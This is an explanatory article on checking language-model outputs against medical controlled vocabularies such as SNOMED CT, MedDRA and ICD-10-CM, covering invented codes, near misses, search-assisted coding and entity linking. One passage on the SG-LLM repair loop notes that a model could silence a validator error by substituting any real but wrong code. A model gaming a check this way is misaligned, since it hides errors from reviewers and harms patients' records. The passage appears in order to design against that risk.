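# Controlled vocabularies as external checks on language model outputs

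## What controlled vocabularies contain and what they can check

A controlled vocabulary is a list of approved terms, each with a fixed identifier, that an organisation maintains so that different people record the same thing in the same way. Among the many in medicine, drug regulators use MedDRA to name side effects, hospitals use SNOMED CT to record what clinicians find, and American health insurers expect diagnoses to be coded in ICD-10-CM. The numbered sections of a legal code work in a similar way. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now write text full of such terms and codes. Because the lists exist independently of the models, software can check a model's output against them, either before someone uses the output or during training, where agreement with the list can count towards the model's score.

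Suppose a model reads a clinic note and writes, "The patient has hypertensive heart disease with heart failure (I11.0)." ICD-10-CM lists I11.0 with that description, so the code and the words agree. It also lists a neighbouring code, I11.9, for hypertensive heart disease without heart failure. Checking the code list can't show which of the two fits this patient, because that depends on the note. If the note reads "no sign of heart failure", the model's sentence is false even though its code and description match. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair of codes to illustrate a near miss, which is a real code that is close to the right one in the hierarchy but wrong.

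### The parts of a vocabulary

Software relies mainly on the identifier. In SNOMED CT this is a number with no meaning of its own (ethanol is 419442005). SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Logical Model* explains that two different concepts can share a synonym, so a reader needs the identifier to know which one a record refers to. ICD-10-CM codes are less opaque. Anyone who knows the scheme can see that I11.0 and I11.9 belong to the same category because both begin with I11.

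Each concept also has names. A SNOMED CT concept has one fully specified name, which is unambiguous but not intended for display in patient records. It also has a preferred term, which clinicians commonly use, and may have other synonyms. For example, according to the release notes for SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026), the editors reviewed more than 100 concepts in which ethanol is the causative agent. They put "ethanol" in the fully specified names, made "alcohol" the preferred wording, and kept or added "ethyl alcohol" as a synonym where appropriate. A model may use any of these wordings for the same concept, and a check that compared spellings would wrongly treat them as different.

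MedDRA is looser about which terms it treats as equivalent. Each of its lowest level terms points to a single preferred term, and *Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021) distinguishes the ways the two can correspond. Some lowest level terms are plain synonyms ("joint inflammation" for "arthritis"), and some are variants in word form ("tongue biopsy" for "biopsy tongue"). Others are quasi-synonyms, which differ in meaning but are treated as equivalent by MedDRA's editors. For example, "bilateral otitis externa", an inflammation of the outer ear canal on both sides, is a quasi-synonym of "otitis externa". A check that compares only preferred terms will therefore not detect when a model reports inflammation in both ears instead of one.

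A hierarchy arranges concepts from specific to general. Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?* shows the levels above the word "queasy". Its preferred term is "Nausea", which is under "Nausea and vomiting symptoms", then "Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms", and at the top the organ class "Gastrointestinal disorders". ICD-10-CM is a tree in which each code has one parent and only the codes at the ends of the branches are valid for billing. In SNOMED CT, a concept can have several parents. Software can use any of these hierarchies to measure how far a wrong code is from the right one. For example, I11.0 and I11.9 are siblings, while a code for a broken wrist would be in another branch.

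SNOMED CT also has relations other than "is a". Its definition of "abscess of heart" includes the relation "finding site", which links it to "heart structure", and "associated morphology", which links it to "abscess". Each link is a triple, a recorded fact of the form subject, relation, object. A vocabulary that records relations between its concepts is an ontology. Rules limit which concepts a relation may join. For instance, "causative agent" cannot start from a body structure, so software can reject some statements as malformed before anyone checks whether they are true.

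The recorded relations do not always capture a term's full meaning. SNOMED International gives the example of "disease" and "drug action", which have identical defining relations (each simply "is a" clinical finding) but different clinical meanings. MedDRA lacks some relations that a doctor would expect. *How to interact with medical terminologies?* (Marcilly, Douze and colleagues, 2020) points out that "Troponin T increased", a blood result that suggests a heart attack, has no link to "Myocardial infarction".

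Editors add and withdraw SNOMED CT concepts between editions, so the result of a lookup means little without the name of the release. The US National Library of Medicine's download page, *SNOMED CT International Edition*, lists the November 2026 edition as current, with a release date of 30 October.

### Four medical vocabularies

MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, belongs to the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common technical requirements for medicines. O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle (2025) describe it in *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*. All three work for the Maintenance and Support Services Organization (MSSO), which keeps MedDRA up to date. Companies and regulators use it to register medical products and to monitor their safety before and after approval. Its 27 organ classes overlap by design,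 so a preferred term can appear under more than one, with one marked as primary.

SNOMED CT covers clinical records more broadly, and its maintainers want what clinicians write to be recorded consistently and processed automatically. ICD-10-CM, the American clinical modification of the International Classification of Diseases, is used mainly for documentation and billing. Physicians Practice's *10 FY 2027 ICD-10 changes that will bounce your claims* (2026) reports that two federal bodies release it, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS).

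In the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), NLM collects names from many vocabularies and gives all names with the same meaning one concept identifier. NLM's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026) reports about 18 million distinct names for about 3.5 million concepts. If a MedDRA term and a SNOMED CT concept have the same UMLS identifier, software can map one to the other.

A concept in one controlled vocabulary often has no direct match in another. MedDRA version 26.1 accounted for 61,441 UMLS concepts, and by NLM's count only 38.6% of those also had a name from SNOMED CT, and 12.0% had one from ICD-10-CM. For the rest, someone has to create a separate map or make a judgement. The September 2026 US edition of SNOMED CT includes one such map, which according to NLM links over 142,000 of its concepts to ICD-10-CM codes.

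The SNOMED CT concept count below comes from SNOMED International's *What is SNOMED CT?*. The MedDRA counts are for the September 2023 version, so current figures will differ somewhat.

| Vocabulary | Maintainer | Size | Releases | Source for the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedDRA | MSSO, for the ICH | 25,916 preferred terms; 77,408 current lowest level terms | 1 March and 1 September | NLM |
| SNOMED CT | SNOMED International | More than 360,000 concepts | Monthly | SNOMED International |
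| ICD-10-CM | NCHS and CMS | About 72,000 billable codes | Annual code set, from 1 October | Yuan and colleagues |
| UMLS | NLM | About 3.53 million concepts from 195 source vocabularies | Twice a year | NLM |

### Four questions for a check

With these parts in hand, a developer can put four different questions to a model's output:

1. Does this code exist?
2. Do the terms in the output match the terms in the source?
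3. Is this the right concept for the text?
4. Is the stated relation on record?

Software can check whether a code such as "I11.0" exists by searching for it in the current release of the vocabulary. This check catches invented codes and requires no understanding of language. A slightly stronger version also compares the code with the description beside it. This comparison is worth making because Yuan and colleagues show a case in which the model gave the right description but the wrong code, a mismatch that can be detected without the patient's note.

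Comparing an output with its source is more complicated. Suppose a note mentions queasiness and a rash, and the model's summary mentions nausea and a fever. The software must first find the terms in both texts and give each a concept identifier, a step known as entity linking. It can then match queasiness to nausea and detect that the rash is missing from the summary and the fever from the note. The method depends on both texts being about the same things, and it can fail on phrases such as "no fever", where the term appears but the finding is absent.

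The question of the right concept is the hardest of the four because it depends on meaning in context. Someone or something has to read the note to decide between I11.0 and I11.9. The vocabulary helps by narrowing the choice. Yuan and colleagues collect the siblings and other relatives of a model's proposed code from the official lists, then ask a language model which candidate fits the note. More than one answer may also be defensible. Marcilly and colleagues describe how drug safety specialists code the same reaction with different MedDRA terms, depending on their profession, their experience and the wording of the original report. For purpura, a small bleed in the skin, they list "purpuric rash", "rash hemorrhagic" and several others.

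To check a stated relation, the software turns the claim into a triple and searches the vocabulary for it. "An abscess of the heart is found in the heart" matches a record in SNOMED CT. The claim that raised troponin T suggests a heart attack would have no match in MedDRA, but this would not show that the claim is false, because the editors may never have set out to include that kind of information.

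### Why the check is outside the model

*Use of SNOMED CT in Large Language Models* (Chang and Sung) notes that models store what they learn implicitly in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which makes the knowledge hard to verify. A model asked to check a code it assigned may repeat its original error. A published vocabulary avoids this problem because the model's output does not change it. Another person can also audit the result by repeating the lookup with the same code, vocabulary release and lookup rule, and should get the same answer.

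Checking entries against a controlled vocabulary does not depend on language models. American hospitals already send their claims through the Medicare Code Editor, which CMS's *Errata* for its October 2026 payment software describes as a program that detects and reports errors in ICD-10 codes.

Of the 37 studies on SNOMED CT and language models from 2018 to 2023 that Chang and Sung reviewed, 28 put SNOMED CT into the model's input, mainly by using its descriptions to enlarge the training text. Only 5 used it as an outside source for the model to consult while answering. Training on a vocabulary may well improve a model, but it does not provide a check, because the terms end up in the same parameters as everything else it learned.

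A check can be more or less external to the model. An existence check is wholly external. A check that uses entity linking, or a second language model to choose among candidates, relies partly on software that makes errors of its own. The vocabulary is still independent, but matching the text to it is less reliable than the vocabulary itself. SNOMED International similarly notes that a terminology on its own "does nothing", because someone has to build it into an application, and the quality of the result depends on the design.

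### Valid is not the same as correct

A code is valid if it is in the current release and allowed for the purpose, such as billing. It is correct if it is also true of the case. According to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Introduction*, SNOMED CT's definitions represent "what is always true about the meaning of concepts". They can include the fact that an abscess of the heart is in the heart, but not whether a particular patient has one. A check that tests only validity will therefore pass a valid code even if it is false of the patient.

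Checks fail in two ways. A miss is a wrong output that the check accepts, such as I11.0 for a patient without heart failure. A false alarm is a correct output that the check rejects, which can happen simply because its list is out of date. For example, ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released* reports 190 new codes effective from 1 October 2026, including C78.31 for cancer that has spread to the larynx. Software with the previous year's list would reject that code.

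Some invented numbers make the arithmetic plain. Suppose a model writes 1,000 codes, of which 100 are wrong for their patients. Of those 100, 30 do not exist and 70 are real codes in the wrong place. An existence check with a slightly old list might then give these counts:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong for the patient | 30 (caught) | 70 (misses) |
| Correct for the patient | 9 (false alarms) | 891 |

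The miss rate is 70% (70 of the 100 wrong codes), and the false alarm rate is 1% (9 of the 900 correct codes). A reviewer who checks the 39 flagged codes will find a real error in 30 of them, but about 7% of the codes that passed are still wrong.

Now suppose that a better model gets only 10 codes in 1,000 wrong and that both rates stay the same. The check catches 3 errors, misses 7 and raises about 10 false alarms. It works as well as before, but there are fewer errors to find, so the reviewer spends most of their time on codes that were right.

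Both rates also depend on what counts as wrong. In the table, "wrong" means wrong for the patient's case, which is the standard that matters to a hospital. If it meant only "not in the current list", an up-to-date existence check would miss no errors, by definition. Judging against the patient's case requires people to read the notes. Yuan and colleagues had experts annotate each of their 207 outpatient notes twice, settled disagreements by arbitration, and kept 120 of the notes for testing.

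## Checking the codes a model writes

An existence check requires the code, the label the model wrote beside it, and the name and release of the vocabulary. The name matters because two vocabularies can use the same code for different things. For example, R01 covers heart murmurs and other cardiac sounds in ICD-10-CM, but means pain from the respiratory system in ICPC-2, the International Classification of Primary Care.

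### The existence check step by step

The check has four steps and stops at the first failure:

1. Test the format. An ICD-10-CM code has three to seven characters, starting with a letter and a digit. If there are more than three, a point follows the third.
2. Look the code up in the chosen release.
3. Confirm that the code is active and usable for the purpose. A code on an American insurance claim, for instance, must have no more specific codes below it.
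4. Compare the model's label with the official label.

Suppose a note describes a cough that has lasted four months, and the model writes "R05.1, chronic cough". The format is right, and the code is in the list and has no subcodes, but the label comparison fails because the official label of R05.1 is "Acute cough". The program can then search the list for the model's wording and find "Chronic cough" at R05.3. It shouldn't swap the codes automatically, because the mismatch shows only that the code or the label is wrong, and someone has to read the note to find out which.

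Here is how the check would treat other outputs for the same note:

| Model's output | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Z99.999W, chronic cough | Fails at the lookup | The format is right, but the code does not exist |
| R05, chronic cough | Fails the test for usable codes | R05 ("Cough") has more specific codes below it |
| R05.1, chronic cough | Fails the label comparison | The official label is "Acute cough" |
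| R05.3, chronic cough | Passes | The code and label agree |

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) gives Z99.999W as an example of an invented code that has the proper format but matches no ICD-10 code. The models in the paper's experiment also put comments and extra notes in the code field, so a program may have to remove such text before checking the code.

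The format test is much more powerful for SNOMED CT because the last digit of every identifier is a check digit, which software can calculate from the other digits. If a model makes up an identifier, the last digit will usually be wrong, and the program can reject the identifier without consulting the list.

To allow for synonyms, the label comparison should cover every name recorded for the code, including the "inclusion terms" that ICD-10-CM lists under many codes. Matching any other wording requires entity linking, which introduces its own errors.

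### How often models invent codes

Models that work from memory often invent codes. In *Are Today’s LLMs Ready to Take Over SNOMED Coding?*, Schmid, Bartschke and colleagues (2025) asked four models for the SNOMED CT name and code of 23 items from the German Corona Consensus Dataset, a standard set of data fields for COVID-19 research. Only 31% of the items had a name and code that existed and matched each other. Two of the models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from 2024. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, were small enough to run on the researchers' own computer, and neither produced a single matching pair.

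It isn't clear whether the 31% describes all the models or only the best one. *Are Today's Large Language Models Ready to Take Over SNOMED Coding*, a longer preprint from the same group (Schmid, Salgado and colleagues, 2025), gives the figure directly after the best result, which came from GPT-4o. It also covers Gemini Flash 2.5 and DeepSeek V3, and every model in the preprint invented some codes.

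Results were worse for drug names. Ahn, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization*, mapped 48 of them to OMOP, a shared format for health data with its own concept identifiers. Working from memory, their model (GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4) got none right. Five of its identifiers did not exist, and the other 43 were real but belonged to different names. A lookup that only checked whether each identifier existed would have missed those 43 errors, which a comparison of labels would have caught.

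*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for newer models, released between September 2025 and February 2026. The models read hospital discharge summaries, listed the clinical phrases they found, and wrote a SNOMED CT code for each from memory. The researchers then looked up every code in SNOMED CT's March 2025 US edition.

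| Model | Nonexistent codes, as a share of all codes written | Nonexistent codes, as a share of distinct codes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% | 34.5% |

Invented codes make up a larger share of distinct codes than of all codes written, because real codes recur more often. When the models also had to give the exact position of each phrase in the text, the invented share of distinct codes reached 55% for Sonnet 4.5.

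Many of the invented codes were for abbreviated blood tests, such as MCV and RDW. A lack of suitable SNOMED CT codes doesn't fully explain this. For each model and set-up, at least half of the 100 phrases that most often led to invented codes had a code in the reference data.

Nearly all the nonexistent codes were malformed, usually because the check digit was wrong. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote codes from LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests, despite the instructions. All three models also mixed in codes from SNOMED CT extensions, which national bodies and companies publish for their own use. A code from the British National Health Service's extension is real, but software built for the US edition can't use it. Another 4% to 5% of the distinct codes were retired. Retired codes remain in the release file with an inactive flag, so a program has to read the flag as well as find the code.

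The difference from the OMOP result probably comes largely from how the two systems number their concepts. An OMOP identifier is a plain number without a check digit (chest pain is 77670), so a made-up number can easily match some other concept. A made-up SNOMED CT identifier is far more likely to match no concept. The existence check works best when valid codes are a tiny fraction of the strings a model might write.

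Removing the invented codes leaves many errors behind. In another set-up, Born and colleagues told the models which phrases to code, and Opus 4.6 gave the reference code for 45% of them. If a program had deleted its nonexistent codes, 52% of the remaining codes would have matched. For GPT-5.2, the share would have risen from 30% to 35%. These accuracy figures are less reliable than the rates of nonexistent codes, because the researchers work for Emtelligent, a company with a competing product, and used its software to add to the reference codes. The rates of nonexistent codes come from lookups in the US edition, which don't depend on those references.

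### Letting the model search the vocabulary

A developer can let the model search for codes before it answers, instead of checking them afterwards. The model can search a terminology server, which is a program that holds a vocabulary and answers searches for its codes and names. Ahn and colleagues connected their model to Athena, the server for OMOP's vocabularies. Given the abbreviation "CP", for example, the model interpreted it as chest pain, searched for that phrase and chose one of the results.

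With the server, all 48 drug names received a real identifier with a matching name. Each took about 5.5 seconds, compared with 2.1 seconds when the model worked from memory. The researchers then tried 150 terms for drugs, procedures and measurements that human experts had already mapped. The system found a real identifier for all 150, while the experts had found one for 142. Independent reviewers judged 12 of the system's mappings for those 142 terms completely wrong, compared with 35 of the experts'. The server eliminated invented identifiers, but about 8% of the system's mappings for those terms still pointed to real concepts with the wrong meaning.

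de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as medical code selectors*, found a similar pattern in 33 models that were available in early 2025. They used 437 short expressions in Brazilian Portuguese that people had typed into a search engine for ICPC-2 codes. For each expression, a search program retrieved a list of candidates, and the model had to choose one code or leave the answer blank. Most models wrote almost no invented codes.

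The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision (the share of the model's codes that are right) and recall (the share of the right codes that the model finds). GPT-4o scored 0.43 from memory and at least 0.70 with the candidates. However, simply taking the top search result scored 0.80, and the best model reached only 0.87. Much of the improvement over memory therefore came from the search.

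The models seldom left the answer blank, and some chose a code even for unintelligible text. In 35% of the wrong choices, the expression was too vague for any code to be relevant. In another 16%, a relevant code existed but the search had not found it. In the remaining 49%, the search had found a relevant code but the model chose a different one. An existence check can't catch any of these errors if the chosen code is real.

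Born and colleagues also tried giving the models five candidates for each phrase. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 then wrote one nonexistent code each, and GPT-5.2 wrote none. The effect on accuracy is unclear, because Opus 4.6's precision fell from 68% to 20% while its score on a measure of overlapping text rose from 9% to 15%.

In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, nine tools for searching the official ICD-10-CM materials, reading the entries and submitting codes. The submission tool rejected any code that an earlier search had not returned, so the models had to search first and couldn't submit an invented code.

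Even so, only 36% to 56% of the submitted codes matched the ones the hospital's coders had assigned. The hospital's codes contain some errors, so the exact shares are uncertain. The models had opened the official entries for 74% to 95% of the wrong codes before submitting them, so in those cases they had seen what the code meant and still misjudged whether it applied to the patient.

Access to the tools helped most with rare codes. Opus 4.6's F1 score rose from 0.18 to 0.35 on rare codes and from 0.50 to 0.58 on common ones. Qwen 3.5 Plus did slightly worse on common codes with the tools than without them.

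The same experiment shows that models can also leave out codes. For an injury, the coding guidelines may call for further codes for its cause and where it happened. Depending on the type of code, 66% to 86% of the injury and external-cause codes that the models missed had not appeared in any of their searches. An existence check tests only the codes in the output, so it can't detect these omissions.

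### Zero invented codes "by construction"

Yu (2025), in *Hybrid-Code v2*, describes a system that assigns ICD-10 codes and offers a proof that it never assigns a nonexistent one. A language model, BioMistral-7B, proposes codes alongside a knowledge base of codes and the phrases that go with them. Each proposed code must then pass five tests:

- The code is in the official codebook.
- The note contains evidence for it.
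- The note does not negate it.
- The condition is current.
- The code does not conflict with the official exclusion rules.

The proof needs only the codebook test. Let *C* be the set of codes in the codebook and *A* the set that the system assigns. The system assigns only codes that pass the test, and only members of *C* pass, so *A* is a subset of *C*. The proof is sound but shows little about the system, because it would also work for a program that guessed codes at random and then looked them up.

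Yu distinguishes a nonexistent code ("Type I hallucination") from a real code that is wrong for the patient ("Type II"), and the guarantee covers only Type I. The system's precision is 92% in the paper's abstract but 88% in its results, so between 8% and 12% of the assigned codes did not match the reference codes. Some of these mismatches may be errors in the reference codes, because Yu converted them to ICD-10 from the older ICD-9 codes that came with the 5,000 test notes, and only 24% of the available conversions were exact. On the notes with exact conversions, precision was 93%.

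The measured rates of nonexistent codes also have problems. Yu reports that at one setting 18% of GPT-4's codes did not exist and 90% were correct. Both are percentages of the same set of codes, and a nonexistent code can't be correct, so they can't add up to more than 100%. In another experiment, Yu switched off only the test for negation and found that 8% of the assigned codes did not exist. If the codebook lookup was still running, as the paper indicates, that figure should have been zero. The proof doesn't depend on these rates, but they are a poor guide to how often unchecked models invent codes.

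The knowledge base also holds only 1,500 of about 78,000 codes, chosen largely because they are common. Yu says the system verifies its candidates against this knowledge base. If so, it may reject a correct code for a rarer condition.

Software added 500 of the 1,500 codes, partly with the help of a language model. In a manual review of 200 of the new entries, 82% linked a phrase to the fully correct code, 11% had the right category but the wrong detail, and 7% were wrong. Entries that a model helped to write are a less independent check than the official list.

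### Near misses

A near miss passes the existence check whenever its label matches its code. To catch such errors, Yuan and colleagues use a procedure with three steps: generate, expand and verify. A model first generates codes for a note. Software then expands each code *c* into a list of candidates by collecting its relatives from the official ICD-10-CM lists:

- Siblings, *S*(*c*), have the same parent as *c*.
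- Cousins, *C*(*c*), have the same grandparent as *c* but are not its siblings.
- One-step neighbours, *N*₁(*c*), are linked to *c* by a cross-reference in the index.
- Two-step neighbours, *N*₂(*c*), are two such links away.

The candidate list is the union of these sets:

Expand(*c*) = *S*(*c*) ∪ *C*(*c*) ∪ *N*₁(*c*) ∪ *N*₂(*c*)

For I11.0, the sibling is I11.9, and the cousins include codes for hypertensive kidney disease. By the formal definition, *c* is one of its own cousins, so the original code remains a candidate. Each type of relative usually adds between ten and a few dozen candidates.

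In the verification step, a language model reads the note and chooses the candidate code that fits best. In one case, the first model had assigned the code for right knee pain (M25.561) to a patient whose left knee hurt. The candidates included the sibling code for left knee pain (M25.562), and the verifier chose it.

Yuan and colleagues tried the procedure on their 120 test notes. They scored the codes with two versions of F1, both on a scale from 0 to 100. Exact F1 gives credit only for the right code. Prefix F1 also gives credit if the codes agree one or two levels further up the hierarchy. With a simple prompt, a 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 43.0 on exact F1, 49.6 with one level of tolerance and 53.8 with two. Giving credit for near misses thus raised its score by up to about 11 points.

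Prefix scores are useful for counting near misses, but they can make a system look safer than it is because they treat codes such as I11.0 and I11.9 as equivalent. *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Bai, Cui and Finkelstein, 2026) compared only the first three characters of each code, so acute and chronic cough counted as the same. Its F1 of 0.87 for gpt-oss-120B therefore can't show how many near misses the model made.

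The gains from verification depended on which model generated the codes. PLM-ICD, in the table below, is an older model built specifically for coding. The last column shows what a perfect verifier could have achieved with the same candidates.

| Source of the first codes | Exact F1 before | After verification | With a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 24.8 | 29.4 | 31.9 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 54.1 |
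| Claude Haiku 3, fine-tuned | 56.9 | 57.6 | 67.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 66.4 |

In their introduction, Yuan and colleagues mention an improvement of up to 16 points for Haiku 3. About 15 of those points came from fine-tuning on 67 annotated notes. Verification added less than one point to the fine-tuned model's score and had no effect on Sonnet 3.5's.

A rough calculation suggests why. Let *p* be the share of codes that the first model gets right, and *r* the share that it gets wrong but for which the right code is among the candidates. Suppose the verifier picks the right candidate with probability *a*. It will then repair *ra* of the codes and spoil *p*(1 − *a*) of them, so it helps only if

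*a* > *p* / (*p* + *r*)

If the F1 scores stand in for these shares, the verifier must be right about 77% of the time to improve on Haiku 3 (41.6 / 54.1) and about 84% of the time to improve on Sonnet 3.5 (55.6 / 66.4). A Sonnet 3.5 verifier chose the right code 82% of the time in a separate test where the candidates always included it. That rate is high enough to improve on Haiku 3 but not on Sonnet 3.5. The method will help better models less unless verifiers also improve.

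Verification can also replace one wrong code with another. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the right code was R79.9, for an unspecified abnormality of blood chemistry. The first model wrote R78.71, for an abnormal level of lead in the blood, and the verifier changed it to R78.9, for an unspecified substance not normally found in blood. Yuan and colleagues considered R78.9 closer in meaning to the right code.

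Another limitation is that the candidates all come from near the first model's guess, so if that guess is in the wrong part of the hierarchy, the right code may not be among them. *KREL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the note instead. GPT-4o picks out the conditions in the note and rewrites each as a search query. Software searches the hierarchy of 72,750 ICD-10-CM codes for matches, and a second model ranks them. GPT-4o then reads the note again and makes the final choice.

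On 61 hospital notes, the list of codes shrank as follows:

| Stage | Average codes per note | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 467 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Ranking | 49 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Final choice by GPT-4o | 10 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The search missed about a quarter of the right codes, and later stages could recover very few of them. The final choice raised precision from 0.11 to 0.48, but about half of the assigned codes were still wrong. KREL's F1 was still 0.51, well above the 0.32 of the best alternative in the same test. About 23% of its wrong codes were siblings of a right one, compared with 33% when the researchers simply prompted a model for codes.

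KREL also gives GPT-4o coding rules from the official materials, along with the candidate codes. For example, one rule says to code the kidney disease before D63.1, anaemia in chronic kidney disease. Only 30 of the 541 correct codes in the test depended on such a rule. KREL found 20 of them, and the alternatives found 6 and 3. Because so few codes depended on a rule, removing the rules lowered the overall F1 only from 0.51 to 0.49.

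A language model makes the final choice in both Yuan and colleagues' procedure and KREL, so the check is only partly external. Misreading the note is a particular risk in KREL, which uses GPT-4o both to find the conditions and to choose the codes, so one mistake could affect both steps.

KREL requires GPT-4o to support each code with a word-for-word quotation from the note, and a program could easily check that the note contains it. For 91% of the correct codes, the quotations included the phrase that human annotators had marked as evidence. Chen and colleagues did not measure this for the wrong codes, where a plausible quotation might mislead a reviewer.

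### Repairing an output before anyone uses it

A system can also run its checks while it is producing an output, and send any errors back to the model. Brens, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins*, present a design of this kind called SG-LLM. It turns a doctor's note into a record in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. The process works as follows:

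1. Software finds phrases in the note that may need codes. For each phrase, it retrieves up to ten candidates from each vocabulary, including SNOMED CT and LOINC.
2. The model writes the record under a schema, a set of rules about which fields the record must have and what kind of value each can hold. Where the model provider supports it, software blocks any output that would break the schema.
3. The official FHIR validator checks the draft. If it finds errors, it lists each one with its location and severity.
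4. The model receives the note, the candidates, its draft and the list of errors, and writes a new version. The validator then checks again, and the model can make up to three repairs.

The schema deals with mistakes of form, such as writing "snomed" where FHIR requires the full web address that identifies the vocabulary. Mistakes of meaning can still get through. For a patient with type 2 diabetes, one model without these safeguards wrote the SNOMED CT code for diabetes in general (73211009) instead of the more specific code (44054006). Both codes are real, so a validator that checks only form and existence would accept either.

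The published algorithm returns the third repair without validating it, so a developer should add a final check. It is too early to say how well SG-LLM works, because Brens and colleagues label the figures in their main results as placeholders for experiments they have not yet run.

If the validator reports that a code does not exist, the model can clear the error during repair by writing any real code, even one that does not fit the patient. An error that software could detect then becomes one that only a reader of the note would notice. SG-LLM's instructions reduce this risk by telling the model to leave out the code and record the condition in words if none of the candidates is right. A developer could also log the rejected codes so that a reviewer can first check the entries the model changed.

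## Linking free text to vocabulary entries

An existence check requires a code to look up, but language models mostly write prose without codes. If a chatbot tells a patient that a drug can cause "trouble sleeping", software must first match the phrase to the MedDRA term "Insomnia". This task is called entity linking, and a program that does it is called a linker.

### From a complaint to a MedDRA term

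A linker usually works in four steps:

1. Detect the mention, which means marking the words that name a symptom, drug or other concept.
2. Retrieve candidates from the vocabulary by similar spelling or similar meaning.
3. Rank the candidates, using the surrounding text.
4. Accept the best candidate or return "no match".

*Overview of the 2025 ALTA Shared Task* (Mollá, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AskaPatient, a forum where people describe their experiences with medicines. A patient taking Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, listed more than a dozen complaints, including "not able to remember things like whether I had done something". The detection step has to separate this phrase from "confusion" just before it and "stomach upset" after it.

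The right MedDRA term is "Memory impairment" (10027175). It has no word in common with the complaint, so a search for matching words would not find it. String matching often fails even on text that professionals write. *CTG-DB* (2026) reports that only 10.5% of the distinct condition names in ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register of clinical trials, matched a MedDRA term exactly. Allowing for small differences in spelling added another 43.8%, which left almost half without a match.

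The alternative is to search by embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a phrase, and phrases with similar meanings should get similar numbers. Software computes an embedding for every term in the vocabulary, then one for the complaint, and retrieves the terms whose embeddings are closest. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

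cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

One embedding for a whole phrase can blur small but important differences, such as the one between the proteins α2-microglobulin and β2-microglobulin. *BELXTR* (Garda and Leser, 2026) avoids this by giving each piece of a word its own embedding. For each piece of the mention, its linker finds the most similar piece of the candidate's name, then averages these similarities. On one collection of gene names, this raised the share of correct first choices from 58% to 82%. It also made the linker almost seven times slower.

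For the memory complaint, the retrieved candidates might include "Amnesia", "Confusional state" and "Memory impairment". The patient mentions confusion separately, which counts against "Confusional state", and "Amnesia" suggests something more serious than the patient described. Context matters even more for abbreviations. In *LongBEL*, Remaki, Tannier and Gérardin (2026) give the example of "PET" in a note about a pregnant woman who has very high blood pressure and protein in her urine. A linker that reads only the nearby words may choose "Petechial haemorrhage", while the rest of the note points to "Pre-eclamptic toxemia".

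A linker needs to be able to reject all its candidates because some phrases have no suitable entry. For example, people who take weight-loss drugs often write about "food noise", meaning persistent thoughts about food, and MedDRA has no good match for it. A linker that always returns its best candidate would give such a phrase a wrong code.

### How often linkers choose the wrong entry

scispaCy is a free software package for biomedical text, and its linker assigns UMLS concept identifiers. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, who use it to score a model's answers during training, report a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.67 on a labelled clinical sample. In other words, 22% of the links it made were wrong, and it failed to link 33% of the concepts correctly. They don't describe the sample, so it is hard to know how far the figures apply to other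 text.

Newer linkers are more accurate than scispaCy. Remaki and colleagues tested several linkers on MedMentions, a collection of biomedical abstracts hand-annotated with UMLS concepts. scispaCy's first choice was right for 54% of the mentions, compared with 81% for the best version of their own linker. The comparison is somewhat unfair to scispaCy, because the other linkers were given the broad group each mention belonged to, such as disorders, and searched only within it. This information may help a lot, since ArboEL, an older linker, scored 77% in the same test but only 69% when Garda and Leser ran it on MedMentions.

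Accuracy also depends on whether a linker has seen similar mentions in training. Garda and Leser tested BELXTR on the usual test sets and on harder versions of them, which leave out duplicates and any mentions that overlap with the training data:

| Type of mention (test set) | Correct first choice, usual version | Correct first choice, harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases (NCBI Disease) | 89% | 74% |
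| Diseases (BC5CDR) | 90% | 76% |
| Chemicals (BC5CDR) | 95% | 89% |
| Chemicals (NLM-Chem) | 81% | 70% |

In all of these tests, the linker received mentions that people had already marked, and every mention had an entry in the vocabulary. The scores therefore don't measure how well software detects mentions or returns "no match". In another test, software had to find the mentions in scientific abstracts before BELXTR linked them. For diseases, 81% of the concepts it returned for each abstract were right, and it found 86% of the correct ones.

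Patients' own words are harder to link to vocabulary entries. In the 2025 ALTA shared task, an annual competition of the Australasian Language Technology Association, teams had to match phrases from patients' posts on AskaPatient to a list of 74,359 MedDRA terms. The final test had 83 phrases, which the organisers had already marked in the posts.

| System | Right on first choice | Right term in top five |
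|---|---|---|
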